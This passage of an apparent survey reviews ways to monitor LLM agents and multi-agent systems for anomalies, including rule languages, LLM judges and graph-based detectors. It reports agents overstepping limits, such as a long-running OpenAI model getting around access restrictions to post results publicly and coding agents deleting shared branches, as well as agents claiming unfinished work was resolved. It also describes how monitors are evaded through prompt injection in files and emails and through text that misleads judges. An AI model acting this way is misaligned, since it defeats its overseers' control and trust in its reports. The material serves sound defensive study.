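Liu and colleagues assume that new runs can add to the known relationships between tools but "cannot invalidate" them. This assumption is reasonable if every training run is good, but a bad run can do permanent damage.

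In the purchasing system, L, C, B and S start on levels 1 to 4. Suppose the training data includes one run that skipped the budget check, L → C → S. Because S appeared third in that run, the algorithm moves it up to level 3 beside B and treats the two as interchangeable. It then splits even a proper purchase into two units, L → C → B and L → C → S, so a run without a budget check consists of one familiar unit and passes the structural check. Thousands of further good runs would not correct the mistake, because the algorithm can move a tool to an earlier level but never to a later one.

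The precondition rules are less fragile than the levels because Liu and colleagues instruct the language model to keep only the conditions that appear in most runs, but they use no similar filter for the levels.

The same assumption causes trouble when a company changes its process. If small orders used to skip the budget check and the company ends that exception, skipping the check will still count as normal until someone rebuilds the levels from recent runs.

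TraceAegis does have an advantage over an autoencoder here because people can read what it has learned. Anyone who knows the purchasing process and reads the list of levels should notice that the budget check and the order are on the same level. A bad run in an autoencoder's training data only slightly changes thousands of numbers.

### Rules that people write

Bad training runs can't corrupt a handwritten rule, because the rule isn't learned from them. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules, each with a trigger, a condition to check and an action to take. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to the user's son, Bob, but the agent might find another Bob. The rule triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm.

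For the skipped check, the trigger would be a call to the submission tool, the condition would be a run with no budget approval, and the action would be to stop before the order goes out.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated household robot, among other agents. Without the rules, the robot carried out many hazardous instructions, including 79% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took only milliseconds.

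They also gave an agent that writes and runs code 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. The rules flagged none in two categories because the agent hadn't written the risky code. Excluding those categories, they flagged 91% of the programs. However, the researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 (17%) harmless and let them run.

The researchers wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results are good evidence that rules can describe and stop known dangers. They don't show that anyone would think of the right rules in advance. In a harder version, OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and they caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

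### Rules about order

Some rules concern the order of events over a whole run, and researchers often write these in linear temporal logic. This adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and F for "eventually". Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, give the example

G(search → F cite)

which means that every search must eventually have a citation after it. A monitor can't declare this rule broken until the run ends, because the citation might still come. By contrast, it can apply the rule "no order before a budget check" as soon as the agent tries to order, and block the call.

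Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of procedure with simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Its compliance score, which is 1 minus the weighted share of rules broken, was still 0.735. An evaluation that checked only the answers would have missed all of these violations. Some of them may have been harmless, since the rules for each task came from a single reference run and models sometimes made calls in parallel that the reference run made one after another.

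Elkoussy and Perez also compared ways of responding to a violation. Blocking the call once with a warning, and letting it through if the agent repeated it, raised compliance in five of the seven models, including from 0.60 to 0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A stricter monitor that ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule left three models less compliant than they were with no monitor, since the agents had no chance to recover. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping partway through a transaction can also do harm. For example, if the purchasing system had already reserved the money, ending the run would leave the budget wrong.

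Naming the deviation can help the agent as well as the operator. When *MENTOR* (2026) blocks a call, it returns advice on which call has to come first or how to repair the arguments. An agent that tried to order too early would learn that it needed a budget check. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which tests agents before release, returns a reason such as a forbidden tool, a missing parameter or an invalid value. Given a list of approved supplier addresses, it would report the misdirected file's destination as an invalid value. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic that can also express time limits, such as a budget approval that expires after an hour.

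The main drawback is that people who know the process have to write the rules and keep them up to date. A wrong rule will also produce the same false alarm in every run that meets its condition. Elkoussy and Perez's current rules don't cover coordination between agents, which is a serious limitation for multi-agent systems.

### Tasks without a fixed workflow

The obvious objection is that many tasks have no workflow to check against. An agent that has to find out why sales fell last quarter might query a database, read customer complaints or write some code, in any order, so a strict process model would flag many good runs. *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) argues that even when designers lay out a process, "loose ends" in the design leave room for behaviour they did not foresee, so runs of the same task can differ.

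Parts of these tasks do have a fixed order. The sales agent can investigate in any order, but it has to remove customers' names before it shares a report and get approval before it emails anyone outside the company. A few rules can cover those requirements and leave the rest open. *MANTRA* (2026) builds compliance tests this way. Since several sequences of calls can be valid, it checks only the properties that every compliant run must have. In its example, an employee asks for a monitor that is already in stock, so any run that creates a purchase order is non-compliant.

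I expect this to work well when harm has to pass through a few specific tools, such as payments or email. It is harder when an agent can run its own code, because a single call can do almost anything and the rule has to detect the danger from the program's text. One AgentSpec rule checks for web addresses that are not on an approved list, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. A program that assembled the address from fragments might well get past a simple text check.

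Fixed rules can also flag a sensible change of plan. Elkoussy and Perez mention an agent that skips a branch of its procedure because an earlier call returned nothing. These rules also miss silent failures, such as a sales report that blames the wrong product even though the names were removed and the approval was given.

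## The case for having a language model read each run

A rule about the sequence of steps can't catch an agent that buys printers when the employee asked for printer paper. Catching that mistake requires comparing the purchase with the request. The same comparison shows whether a flood of calls to the catalogue is harmless. On this view, whether a tool call is abnormal depends on what the user asked for, so a detector has to read the whole run. A language model can do this for every run, which people can't.

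*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's coding agent. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project's code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another user asked it to cancel a job, and it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Coding agents delete branches and jobs all the time, so a baseline fitted to past tool calls might well pass both commands.

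### What the judge reads

An LLM judge needs the least compute when it reads only the user's request and the agent's final reply, rather than the whole trace. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much this kind of judge misses.

The test used a simulated support desk. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, refunds the money or escalates the case, and then replies. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, by planting a single fault in a correct run each time. In one type, the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, much like the skipped budget check.

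Four of the six types leave the reply exactly as it was. Qwen2.5 14B, an open model from 2024, judged the runs in two ways:

| What the judge read | Flagged, of 200 faulty runs with an unchanged reply | Flagged, of 100 correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 109 | 33 |
| Every step | 200 | 0 |

The judge in the first row read exactly the same text for each of these faulty runs as for the correct run behind it, and gave both the same verdict, so it didn't detect the faults. It still flagged some of the faulty runs because it flagged many refund replies whether or not anything was wrong, and many of the planted faults were in refund runs. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the share of correct originals flagged from the share of faulty runs flagged. On these faults, the difference is 0 for the judge that read the reply and 1 for the judge that read every step.

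The judge's instructions also matter. When Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only about the reply, the difference fell from 1 to 0.69. The judge still caught every refund issued without an eligibility check, but it caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

Eight handwritten rules also caught every skipped check, at almost no cost. The judge did better on the repeated lookup, which broke none of the rules. Mohammadi later wrote a rule that caught all 50 repeated lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original checks had passed.

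Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. When Qwen2.5 itself handled 60 support cases, the rules and an outcome check found 13 bad runs, but the judge that read every step flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the agent looked up the order, stopped and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution.

### Instructions and verdicts

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model (Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic first described) reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then allows or blocks the agent's next action. Searches, file reads and edits inside the project folder skip this check because they can do little lasting damage.

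The judge's instructions are a fixed template with three parts that users can change: which servers and code repositories to trust, what to block, and what exceptions to make. The default template has more than twenty blocking rules, including rules against mass deletion of stored data and switching off logs. Under the template, the judge must consider what a command would actually do, and treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

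The judge reaches its verdict in up to two stages. First it gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If that answer is to block, the judge reasons step by step about the same text and decides again. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
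| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. So the judge erred most often in comparing the action with the request, which is the main reason for using a judge.

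Handoffs make this comparison harder. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's judge therefore checks the instruction at the handoff, while the user's messages are still available, and reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back. In the purchasing system, a judge at the first handoff could detect that the employee wrote "printer paper" but the lookup agent passed on "printers".

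### Traces too long to read at once

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at a time. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, asked models to judge runs of hundreds of steps, and several returned errors because the records were too large.

One solution is to shorten the record. *TraceSIR* (2026) compresses any thought, action or result that exceeds a set length. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries. Both approaches could lose a small detail that matters, such as the address in the misdirected file.

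Another solution is to search the record in pieces. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes two ways to do this for a failed multi-agent run. In the step-by-step method, the judge reads step 1, then steps 1 and 2, and so on until it finds an error. In binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then does the same with that half until one step is left. A 400-step log could take 400 readings with the first method but at most nine with the second. But binary search always identifies some step as the error, even if nothing went wrong, so it is useful only once something else has shown that the run failed.

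### Training a model to find the first faulty step

A judge that also names the faulty step lets an operator return the agent to the state just before it, instead of restarting the whole task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small model to do this for three types of anomaly:

| Type | Definition | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | Bad reasoning or a wrong action keeps the agent from completing the task | The catalogue agent searches for an invalid item number, and no order goes out |
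| Process inefficiency | The agent completes the task, but a shorter run would have had the same result | The budget agent checks the same budget three times |
| Unwarranted continuation | The agent carries on although the task is impossible or already done | The supplier confirms the order, and the submission agent sends it again |

The skipped budget check does not clearly fit this scheme, because the order goes out and the run is shorter than it should be.

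To get examples, the researchers started with good runs from AgentBank, a collection that covers reasoning, maths, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks (acting in a physical or simulated space). A model checked the reasoning in these runs, and 34,436 passed. The researchers then altered one step in each run, usually in the middle. For a task failure, they inserted a logical mistake, a wrong tool or an invalid argument. For an inefficiency, they added a loop or detour. For an unwarranted continuation, they removed a tool the agent needed, or added a message that the task was complete and had the agent ignore it. A language model then wrote the rest of the run to follow from the altered step.

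This produced 31,742 usable abnormal runs, each with a known first faulty step. Pairing each run with its normal original gave 63,484 samples. People reviewed 500 samples and agreed with the labeled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and the labeled faulty step in 94.5%.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on these samples. It reads a run and outputs a verdict and the number of the first faulty step. They tested it on samples held out from training, against models without this training:

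| Model | F1 | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.7% | 3.3% |

The F1 here is the average of two scores, one for finding abnormal runs and one for recognising normal runs, so flagging every run as abnormal would score only 33%. Exact localisation requires the right step number and a description that roughly matches the actual error. The researchers added the description requirement because models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often by guessing.

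Another experiment tested the model on embodied tasks after leaving them out of its training. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a model trained on such tasks, but exact localisation fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. An operator with a new kind of agent could therefore expect this model to detect many faulty runs, but would have less reason to trust the step it identifies as the fault.

Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can't locate errors at any scale, but the ones they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the test provides no evidence about frontier models. In the abnormal runs, a language model wrote everything after the altered step, so TrajAD may have learned partly to detect where the writing changes. Its good detection on embodied tasks doesn't rule this out, since the writing would change there too.

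### Google's statistical filter and judge

Having a large model read every run of a busy system is expensive. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026, runs a cheap statistical check on all traffic and has a language model read only the sessions that the check flags as unusual.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an inventory agent with a tool that lists stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has the entire catalogue. No call returns an error or explicitly breaks a policy. The statistical pass flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then reads the exchange, identifies systematic scraping (bulk copying) and explains the verdict in plain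 language. If a case needs closer study, a third layer examines individual tool calls and the history of their arguments.

The result is a "Resource exhaustion" finding with critical severity and a 95% probability. Its recommendations include limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool. But an employee checking the stock could make the same calls for a good reason, so the judge also needs information about what this user is allowed to do. Google is developing a way for customers to describe their own anomalies, in ordinary language and fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. Google Cloud's documentation gives no recall or false positive rate, so readers can't tell how far to trust the 95%.

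The statistical pass also limits what the judge can find. If an agent approves a private purchase as office equipment, the run follows the usual path with the usual number of calls, so the statistical pass would probably never send it to the judge.

### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions called for posting them to a public code repository, and the model got around restrictions on outside access to post them there. In another case, each step could look acceptable, but together the steps led towards something nobody would have approved.

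OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it grows, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that all the actions they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so its low rating seems partly due to luck. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

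The account has no figures for how many sessions the monitor reads, what share of use it covers or how often it raises a false alarm. The replay is reasonable evidence that the safeguards work on failures OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence that they work on new ones.

### Cost and delay

Reading each run takes time and computing power. Mohammadi's judge took 10.4 seconds per run on one workstation, and the judge in the LumiMAS study was similarly slow.

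The usual reply is to save careful reasoning for suspicious cases, as Google and Anthropic both do. In Anthropic's test, the quick first stage cleared 91.5% of harmless calls, so the judge rarely had to reason at length. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge uses a small number of extra tokens per tool call, which the company no longer charges to users on most of its subscription plans.

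Delay is harder to avoid. Google's detector runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but an application can use its findings only to block later calls. Anthropic's judge can stop a call before it happens, but the agent has to wait for each verdict.

Mistaken refusals cause delay too. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a run with 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, if the errors are independent. Anthropic's system returns each refusal to the agent with a reason, so that the agent can try another approach. It turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

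Human approval also takes time, and people do it badly when they have to do it often. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. These are the company's own figures, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. The study also didn't compare auto mode's judge with a simple list of forbidden commands, which might have caught many of the dangerous ones.

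### Inconsistent verdicts

A language model judge can give different verdicts on identical text. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdict varied on 10 of the pairs, and its verdicts changed 6.4% of the time on average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took 11 votes on average for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 votes.

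Those judges compared pairs of answers, which can be very close. Judges of agent runs have been more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an agent had not finished its review, deciding whether it had admitted this, left it out or claimed to be done. All eight repeated verdicts agreed on 91.1% of runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) found high agreement between repeated scores on concrete matters such as an agent's choice of tools, and somewhat lower agreement on the quality of its plan.

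Access to evidence also seems to make a judge more consistent. After an update to the software that ran the model, Mohammadi's step-reading judge gave the same decision as before on 392 of 400 runs, while the reply-only judge did so on 289. A judge without the relevant evidence is partly guessing, so a small change can alter its decision.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In the same study, a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the 14B judge tripled the time per run to 30.2 seconds without a measurable gain, because the three verdicts often contained the same mistake.

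### Text that misleads the judge

A judge may accept what the agent writes as true. One fault in Mohammadi's test added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that no step had mentioned. In one such run, the judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. Of the four promises in the test, the judge flagged one all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

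Nobody had designed those sentences to fool a judge, but an attacker could fool one by putting text that favours a harmful action into a web page or file that the agent reads.

Anthropic responds by withholding the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls, so that the judge sees what the agent did without the agent's explanation. When the company tried including this text, the judge did worse on the test of overstepping actions. Without the text, though, the judge can't trace where a value came from. In the purchasing system, it could notice that the employee never mentioned the supplier's new address, but it couldn't tell whether the agent had found the address in the supplier database or made it up.

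An operator can restore some of this context without relying on the agent's account. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the judge with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the judge more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private. These and other changes reduced the judge's miss rate on the attacks from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved judge caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

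## The case for watching the whole system rather than each agent

A judge can read everything one agent did, find nothing wrong and be right about that agent, while the system as a whole does harm. Suppose a supplier's catalogue page says that every order must state the department's remaining budget. The purchasing system handles a request for paper like this:

| Agent | What it does | Why it passes a check |
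|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Passes on "printer paper" | This matches the request |
| Catalogue | Passes on the price and the supplier's ordering requirements | It does this for every item |
| Budget | Approves the purchase and reports a balance of $48,000 | It reports the balance with every approval |
| Submission | Fills in the required fields and sends the order to the usual address | The address is on the approved list |

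The path is the normal L → C → B → S, the number of calls is ordinary and the employee gets the paper. But the supplier now knows how much the department has left to spend. No single agent both looked up the balance and sent it outside, so a detector has to follow the balance from the budget tool to the supplier.

Loops and cascading errors can also be hard to find by watching one agent at a time. When the catalogue and budget agents keep passing a task back and forth, each is doing its job. If the catalogue agent mistakes the price of one sheet for the price of a box, the budget agent approves the wrong total and the submission agent sends the order, though both are working correctly.

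Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, tried to measure this effect. They ran six agents on the same task with and without an attack on one agent's tool, and calculated how far the attack moved each agent's state s, represented as a list of numbers:

deviation = ‖s(attacked) − s(normal)‖ / ‖s(normal)‖

In the pilot, no agent's state moved by more than 3.00%, but the combined state of the system moved by 51.78%. The gap depends heavily on how the states are combined. If the six agents' states were placed end to end, the combined state could not move by more than 3%. An average of the states can move further, but only if they largely cancel out and leave a small number to divide by. The pilot shows that a system-level measure can change a lot when the agents' own measures barely move, but it doesn't show that attacks generally become 17 times larger as they spread.

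### Drawing a run as a graph

To check a whole system, a detector needs a record of what each agent sent and to which agent or tool. This record is usually represented as a directed graph, in which agents and tools are nodes and each message or tool call is an edge. For example, a purchase is a path from the lookup agent to the submission agent, with a branch from each agent to its tool. Each edge also stores the contents of the message or call and its time, which preserves the order of events.

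An operator can draw one graph of the links that the system's configuration permits and, for each run, another of the links that the agents used. If a lookup agent messages a submission agent directly and the configuration doesn't permit that link, the second graph has an edge that the first lacks.

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages. Some systems give them a ledger, a shared record of plans and results. A false entry there may do no harm until another agent reads it several rounds later. Including the ledger as a node in the graph keeps this connection visible.

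### SentinelAgent's three checks

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, describe a monitor that builds this graph as the agents work and checks it at three levels:

- **Nodes.** The monitor compares each agent's behaviour with its role and permissions. One model looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and for made-up tool calls. This check should catch a catalogue agent that calls the submission tool.
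- **Edges.** Another tool reads the messages between nodes for hidden instructions. It might recognise the supplier's demand for the department's balance as one.
- **Paths.** The monitor compares the sequence of steps with a library of attack paths. If it finds a match, it repeats the node and edge checks with a lower threshold for raising an alarm. If these still find nothing, a person reviews the run.

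A language model builds the library by reading the agents' roles and tools and listing their expected behaviour and the likely attacks. Security staff then correct the list. The monitor could instead treat every unpredicted path as an attack, but He and colleagues expect this would cause too many false alarms. The path check is therefore closer to a set of handwritten rules than to a learned baseline. It would miss the budget leak because the leak follows the normal path.

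The evaluation has two case studies. The first is an email assistant with three agents, which classify, summarise and answer messages. In one attack, the assistant receives an email containing a malicious link and a request to forward it to someone else, and the assistant does. In the other, a sender asks what the user is doing right now, and the assistant checks the calendar and replies with details of a family dinner.

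SentinelAgent detected both attacks. He and colleagues cite the step from the classifier to the responder as a path deviation, but they also note that the attacks share a path with normal use, and two of the assistant's normal workflows include that step. The detections must therefore have relied mostly on the checks on nodes and edges.

The second case study is Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose system, in which an orchestrator assigns tasks to other agents. A text file contains a false statement that its contents can be seen only by running it as a program. The agents run it, and it uploads a settings file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced this attack through the orchestrator to the agent that ran the code.

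The case studies are useful examples of the explanations a graph makes possible, but an operator couldn't use them to estimate how many attacks the monitor would miss. He and colleagues report no recall or false positive rate and built the attack runs themselves, so they are too generous in calling these results strong empirical support for their approach.

### BlindGuard's comparison with other agents

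Another way to use the graph is to look for the agent that differs most from the others. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, start by turning each agent's response into an embedding. For each agent they join three lists of numbers: its own embedding, the average for the neighbours that send it messages, and the average for the whole system. A small network turns these into one list, zᵢ, and the anomaly score is

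score(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

N is the number of agents, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. A higher score means the agent is more abnormal.

Suppose five honest agents and three attackers discuss a question. If similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between the groups, each honest agent scores −5/8 and each attacker scores −3/8. The attackers have the higher scores, so the detector flags them. With five attackers and three honest agents, it would flag the honest ones.

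BlindGuard trains on normal runs and needs no labelled attacks. It creates artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some agents' embeddings, and training then places normal agents close together and the altered ones further away. *G-Safeguard* (2025) presents an earlier graph detector that learns from labelled attacks. When Miao and colleagues trained that detector on prompt injections and tested it on memory attacks, its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.64, against 0.73 to 0.79 for BlindGuard.

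The main tests used eight agents running on GPT-4o mini, three of them compromised, in four layouts: a chain, a tree, a star and a random graph. BlindGuard's AUROC varied with the attack:

- For prompt injection, it was 0.60 to 0.86.
- For tool attacks, such as using a tool to steal private information, it was 0.80 to 0.94.
- For memory attacks (memory poisoning), it was 0.73 to 0.89.

These AUROC scores seem to be based only on which three agents the detector flagged in each run, rather than on its full ranking of all eight. They are all consistent with a test of 60 runs, with 180 attackers and 300 normal agents in total, where AUROC is the average of the share of attackers flagged and the share of normal agents left unflagged. If so, BlindGuard caught between 49% and 92% of the attackers, while flagging three agents at random would catch 37.5%.

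Flagging exactly three agents also requires knowing the number of attackers, which an operator would not know. Miao and colleagues tried a fixed score threshold instead. For memory attacks in the star layout, 15.7% of agents behaved maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds with the threshold, compared with 9.3% when the detector flagged three agents and 27% with no defence. In the chain layout, the two methods did equally well.

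BlindGuard was also tested on systems of 20 and 50 agents. It reduced the share of agents behaving badly after three rounds of a memory attack from 29.5% to 5.6% with 20 agents, and from 20.9% to 3.8% with 50. The reported results for these tests cover only the attack's success, not how many honest agents BlindGuard flagged.

### Agents that differ for good reasons

BlindGuard assumes that honest agents resemble one another more than they resemble attackers. Miao and colleagues describe this assumption failing on a question about the chance that a student will have to hand in his homework. The detector flagged some honest agents that used an unusual calculation or layout, and missed some attackers that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as the teacher's mood.

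This is a larger problem for a team of specialists. The budget agent writes about balances and the catalogue agent about products, so they differ in every normal purchase. The network might learn to place them close together if it is trained on that system's own runs. But the published tests gave all the agents the same question, so they provide little evidence about teams that divide the work.

The tests may also fail to show the harm false alarms can do. On questions without an attack, BlindGuard left the system's accuracy almost unchanged, at 88% or more in every layout. When several agents answer the same question, the others can usually make up for one that the detector cuts off. But if the detector cut off a system's only budget agent, no purchase could go through.

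### XG-Guard's comparison with the topic

An embedding of a whole response can also obscure a few dangerous words. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which scores both the whole response and its individual tokens. It averages the agents' representations to get the theme of the current conversation and measures how far each agent is from that theme. A discussion of medicine therefore gets a different baseline from a discussion of arithmetic.

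XG-Guard also trains without labelled attacks. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation rather than the theme of a different conversation. Like BlindGuard, it depends on most agents being honest, because attackers also contribute to the average.

Unusual words can pull the token-level theme towards the attackers, so that the honest agents look odd. XG-Guard therefore combines the two scores as

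final score = response score + covariance × token score

after putting both on a common scale. The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to rise together across agents. If they rank the agents in opposite orders, it is negative and reverses the token score. This correction matters a great deal: when Pan and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, AUROC on tool attacks fell from about 0.99 to 0.48.

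Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard with the same attack types, four layouts and test design as Miao and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.87 to 0.99 for prompt injection, 0.99 to nearly 1 for tool attacks and 0.91 to nearly 1 for memory attacks. Pan and colleagues say it exceeded 0.9 in every setting, but two of the prompt injection results were 0.871 and 0.898.

XG-Guard can also highlight the words that contributed most to an alarm, such as "find the personal details". This gives a reviewer somewhere to start, though XG-Guard sometimes highlights punctuation marks.

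### MAScope's record of files and connections

All these graphs depend on the agents' own logs, which don't record what happens outside the agent framework, such as which files a script opens.

Wei, Shen and colleagues describe MAScope, a system that fills this gap, in *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection*, a poster for the 2026 NDSS security conference. MAScope joins the agents' messages and tool calls to events recorded by the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each event has a subject, an operation, an object and a time, for example "script, read, private key, 10:42". MAScope matches the two sets of records by their times and by shared identifiers such as process numbers, file paths and network addresses.

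In the poster's example, a web agent downloads a configuration document, a code agent reads it and changes a script, and an executor agent runs the script. These are all normal steps, but the document has led the code agent to add instructions that read a private login key and send it to an unknown server.

MAScope follows the document, the script and the key across the agents, and applies three policies:

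- Intent consistency asks whether the actions fit the user's request. Reading the key does not.
- Data confidentiality asks whether sensitive data has left the permitted area. The key has.
- Role compliance asks whether each agent stayed within its job. A web agent that ran scripts would violate this policy.

The second policy should catch the budget leak, provided someone has marked the balance as sensitive. The leak would not be visible from the kernel alone, because the order file looks like any other. MAScope also uses a language model to extract sensitive items from the agents' text, which might identify the balance as it moves between messages.

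The evidence for MAScope is this one worked case. Wei and colleagues leave measuring detection rates and the overhead of running the system to future work.

### Coordination measures in use

Operators can also watch how agents interact without reading what they write. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends tracking five measures for each multi-agent workflow. The table applies them to the purchasing system, with invented numbers.

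| Measure | Example of an anomaly |
|---|---|
| Message rate between agents | The catalogue and budget agents exchange 40 messages per order instead of one |
| Workflow frequency | The system starts 300 purchases an hour instead of 20 |
| Response time | The budget agent takes 30 seconds to answer instead of two |
| Error rate for each pair | One in five handoffs from the catalogue agent to the budget agent fails, instead of one in 100 |
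| Changes in the graph | The lookup agent messages the submission agent directly |

Counting messages by sender and receiver can reveal a change that an agent's totals don't show. Suppose the budget agent normally receives 100 messages an hour, all from the catalogue agent. One hour, it receives 90 from the catalogue agent and 10 from the lookup agent. Its total is still 100, but the graph has a new link, and 10 requests have skipped the catalogue agent.

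AWS also suggests regularly searching the logs for loops, instructions from unexpected senders and attempts to use resources outside an agent's scope. It recommends comparing the results with alerts about unusual activity in the agents' accounts, because a sudden call to a new service is easier to interpret if the investigator can see which agent made it.

These measures take little compute and are easy to understand, but they would miss the budget leak, because the usual agents exchange the usual number of messages. They are better at detecting loops, floods of messages and new links between agents.

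### How much the system view adds

SAIGuard provides the most direct test because Shi and colleagues removed parts of it one at a time. Before the system delivers a message, SAIGuard estimates how the message would change the agents over the next few rounds. It uses a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the edges of a graph, with each layer standing for one round of communication. SAIGuard then scores the result by its reconstruction error, as LumiMAS does, and raises an alarm if the error is too large for any agent or the whole system.

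On memory attacks, the full version had an F1 of 98.7%, compared with 96.0% without the simulated spread and 97.8% without the system-level part of training. The system view therefore helped, but most of the attacks were detectable without it.

That is not surprising, since these attacks put false or malicious text into a message or an agent's memory, where a local check can find it. The argument for watching the whole system is strongest for cases like the budget leak, in which each message looks acceptable. A good test would include many such cases and compare a system-level detector with one that reads each agent separately, using the same logs. MAScope's example and SentinelAgent's case studies are closer to this, but they are too few to give a detection rate.

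### Costs of a central view

Collecting every agent's records in one place creates a store with more sensitive information than any one agent needs. In the purchasing system, this store would hold employees' requests, suppliers' prices and every department's balance.

The monitor also becomes a valuable target. SentinelAgent has privileged access to the system's records, and He et al. assume that nobody has compromised it. They acknowledge that its language model has the usual weaknesses of an LLM judge, and that maintaining the graph could take a lot of computation in long runs or large systems.

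Watching the whole system can take little computation when there are few agents. Miao and colleagues report that three rounds took 0.53 minutes without BlindGuard and 0.56 with it, a difference of about two seconds. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of agents. Four agents have 12 possible sender-receiver pairs, while 50 have 2,450, and each pair that communicates may need its own baseline.

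Waiting for the agents' responses can also mean acting too late to prevent harm. BlindGuard examines what an agent has written before the next round begins, so it can stop a false claim from spreading, but it can't recover data that the agent has already sent through a tool. Shi and colleagues also object that isolating an agent disrupts the others' work, especially if that agent is at the centre of the graph. SAIGuard blocks any message from outside that it flags. If an attacker altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard deletes it and has the sender write it again, which keeps both agents available.

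### Agents created for one task

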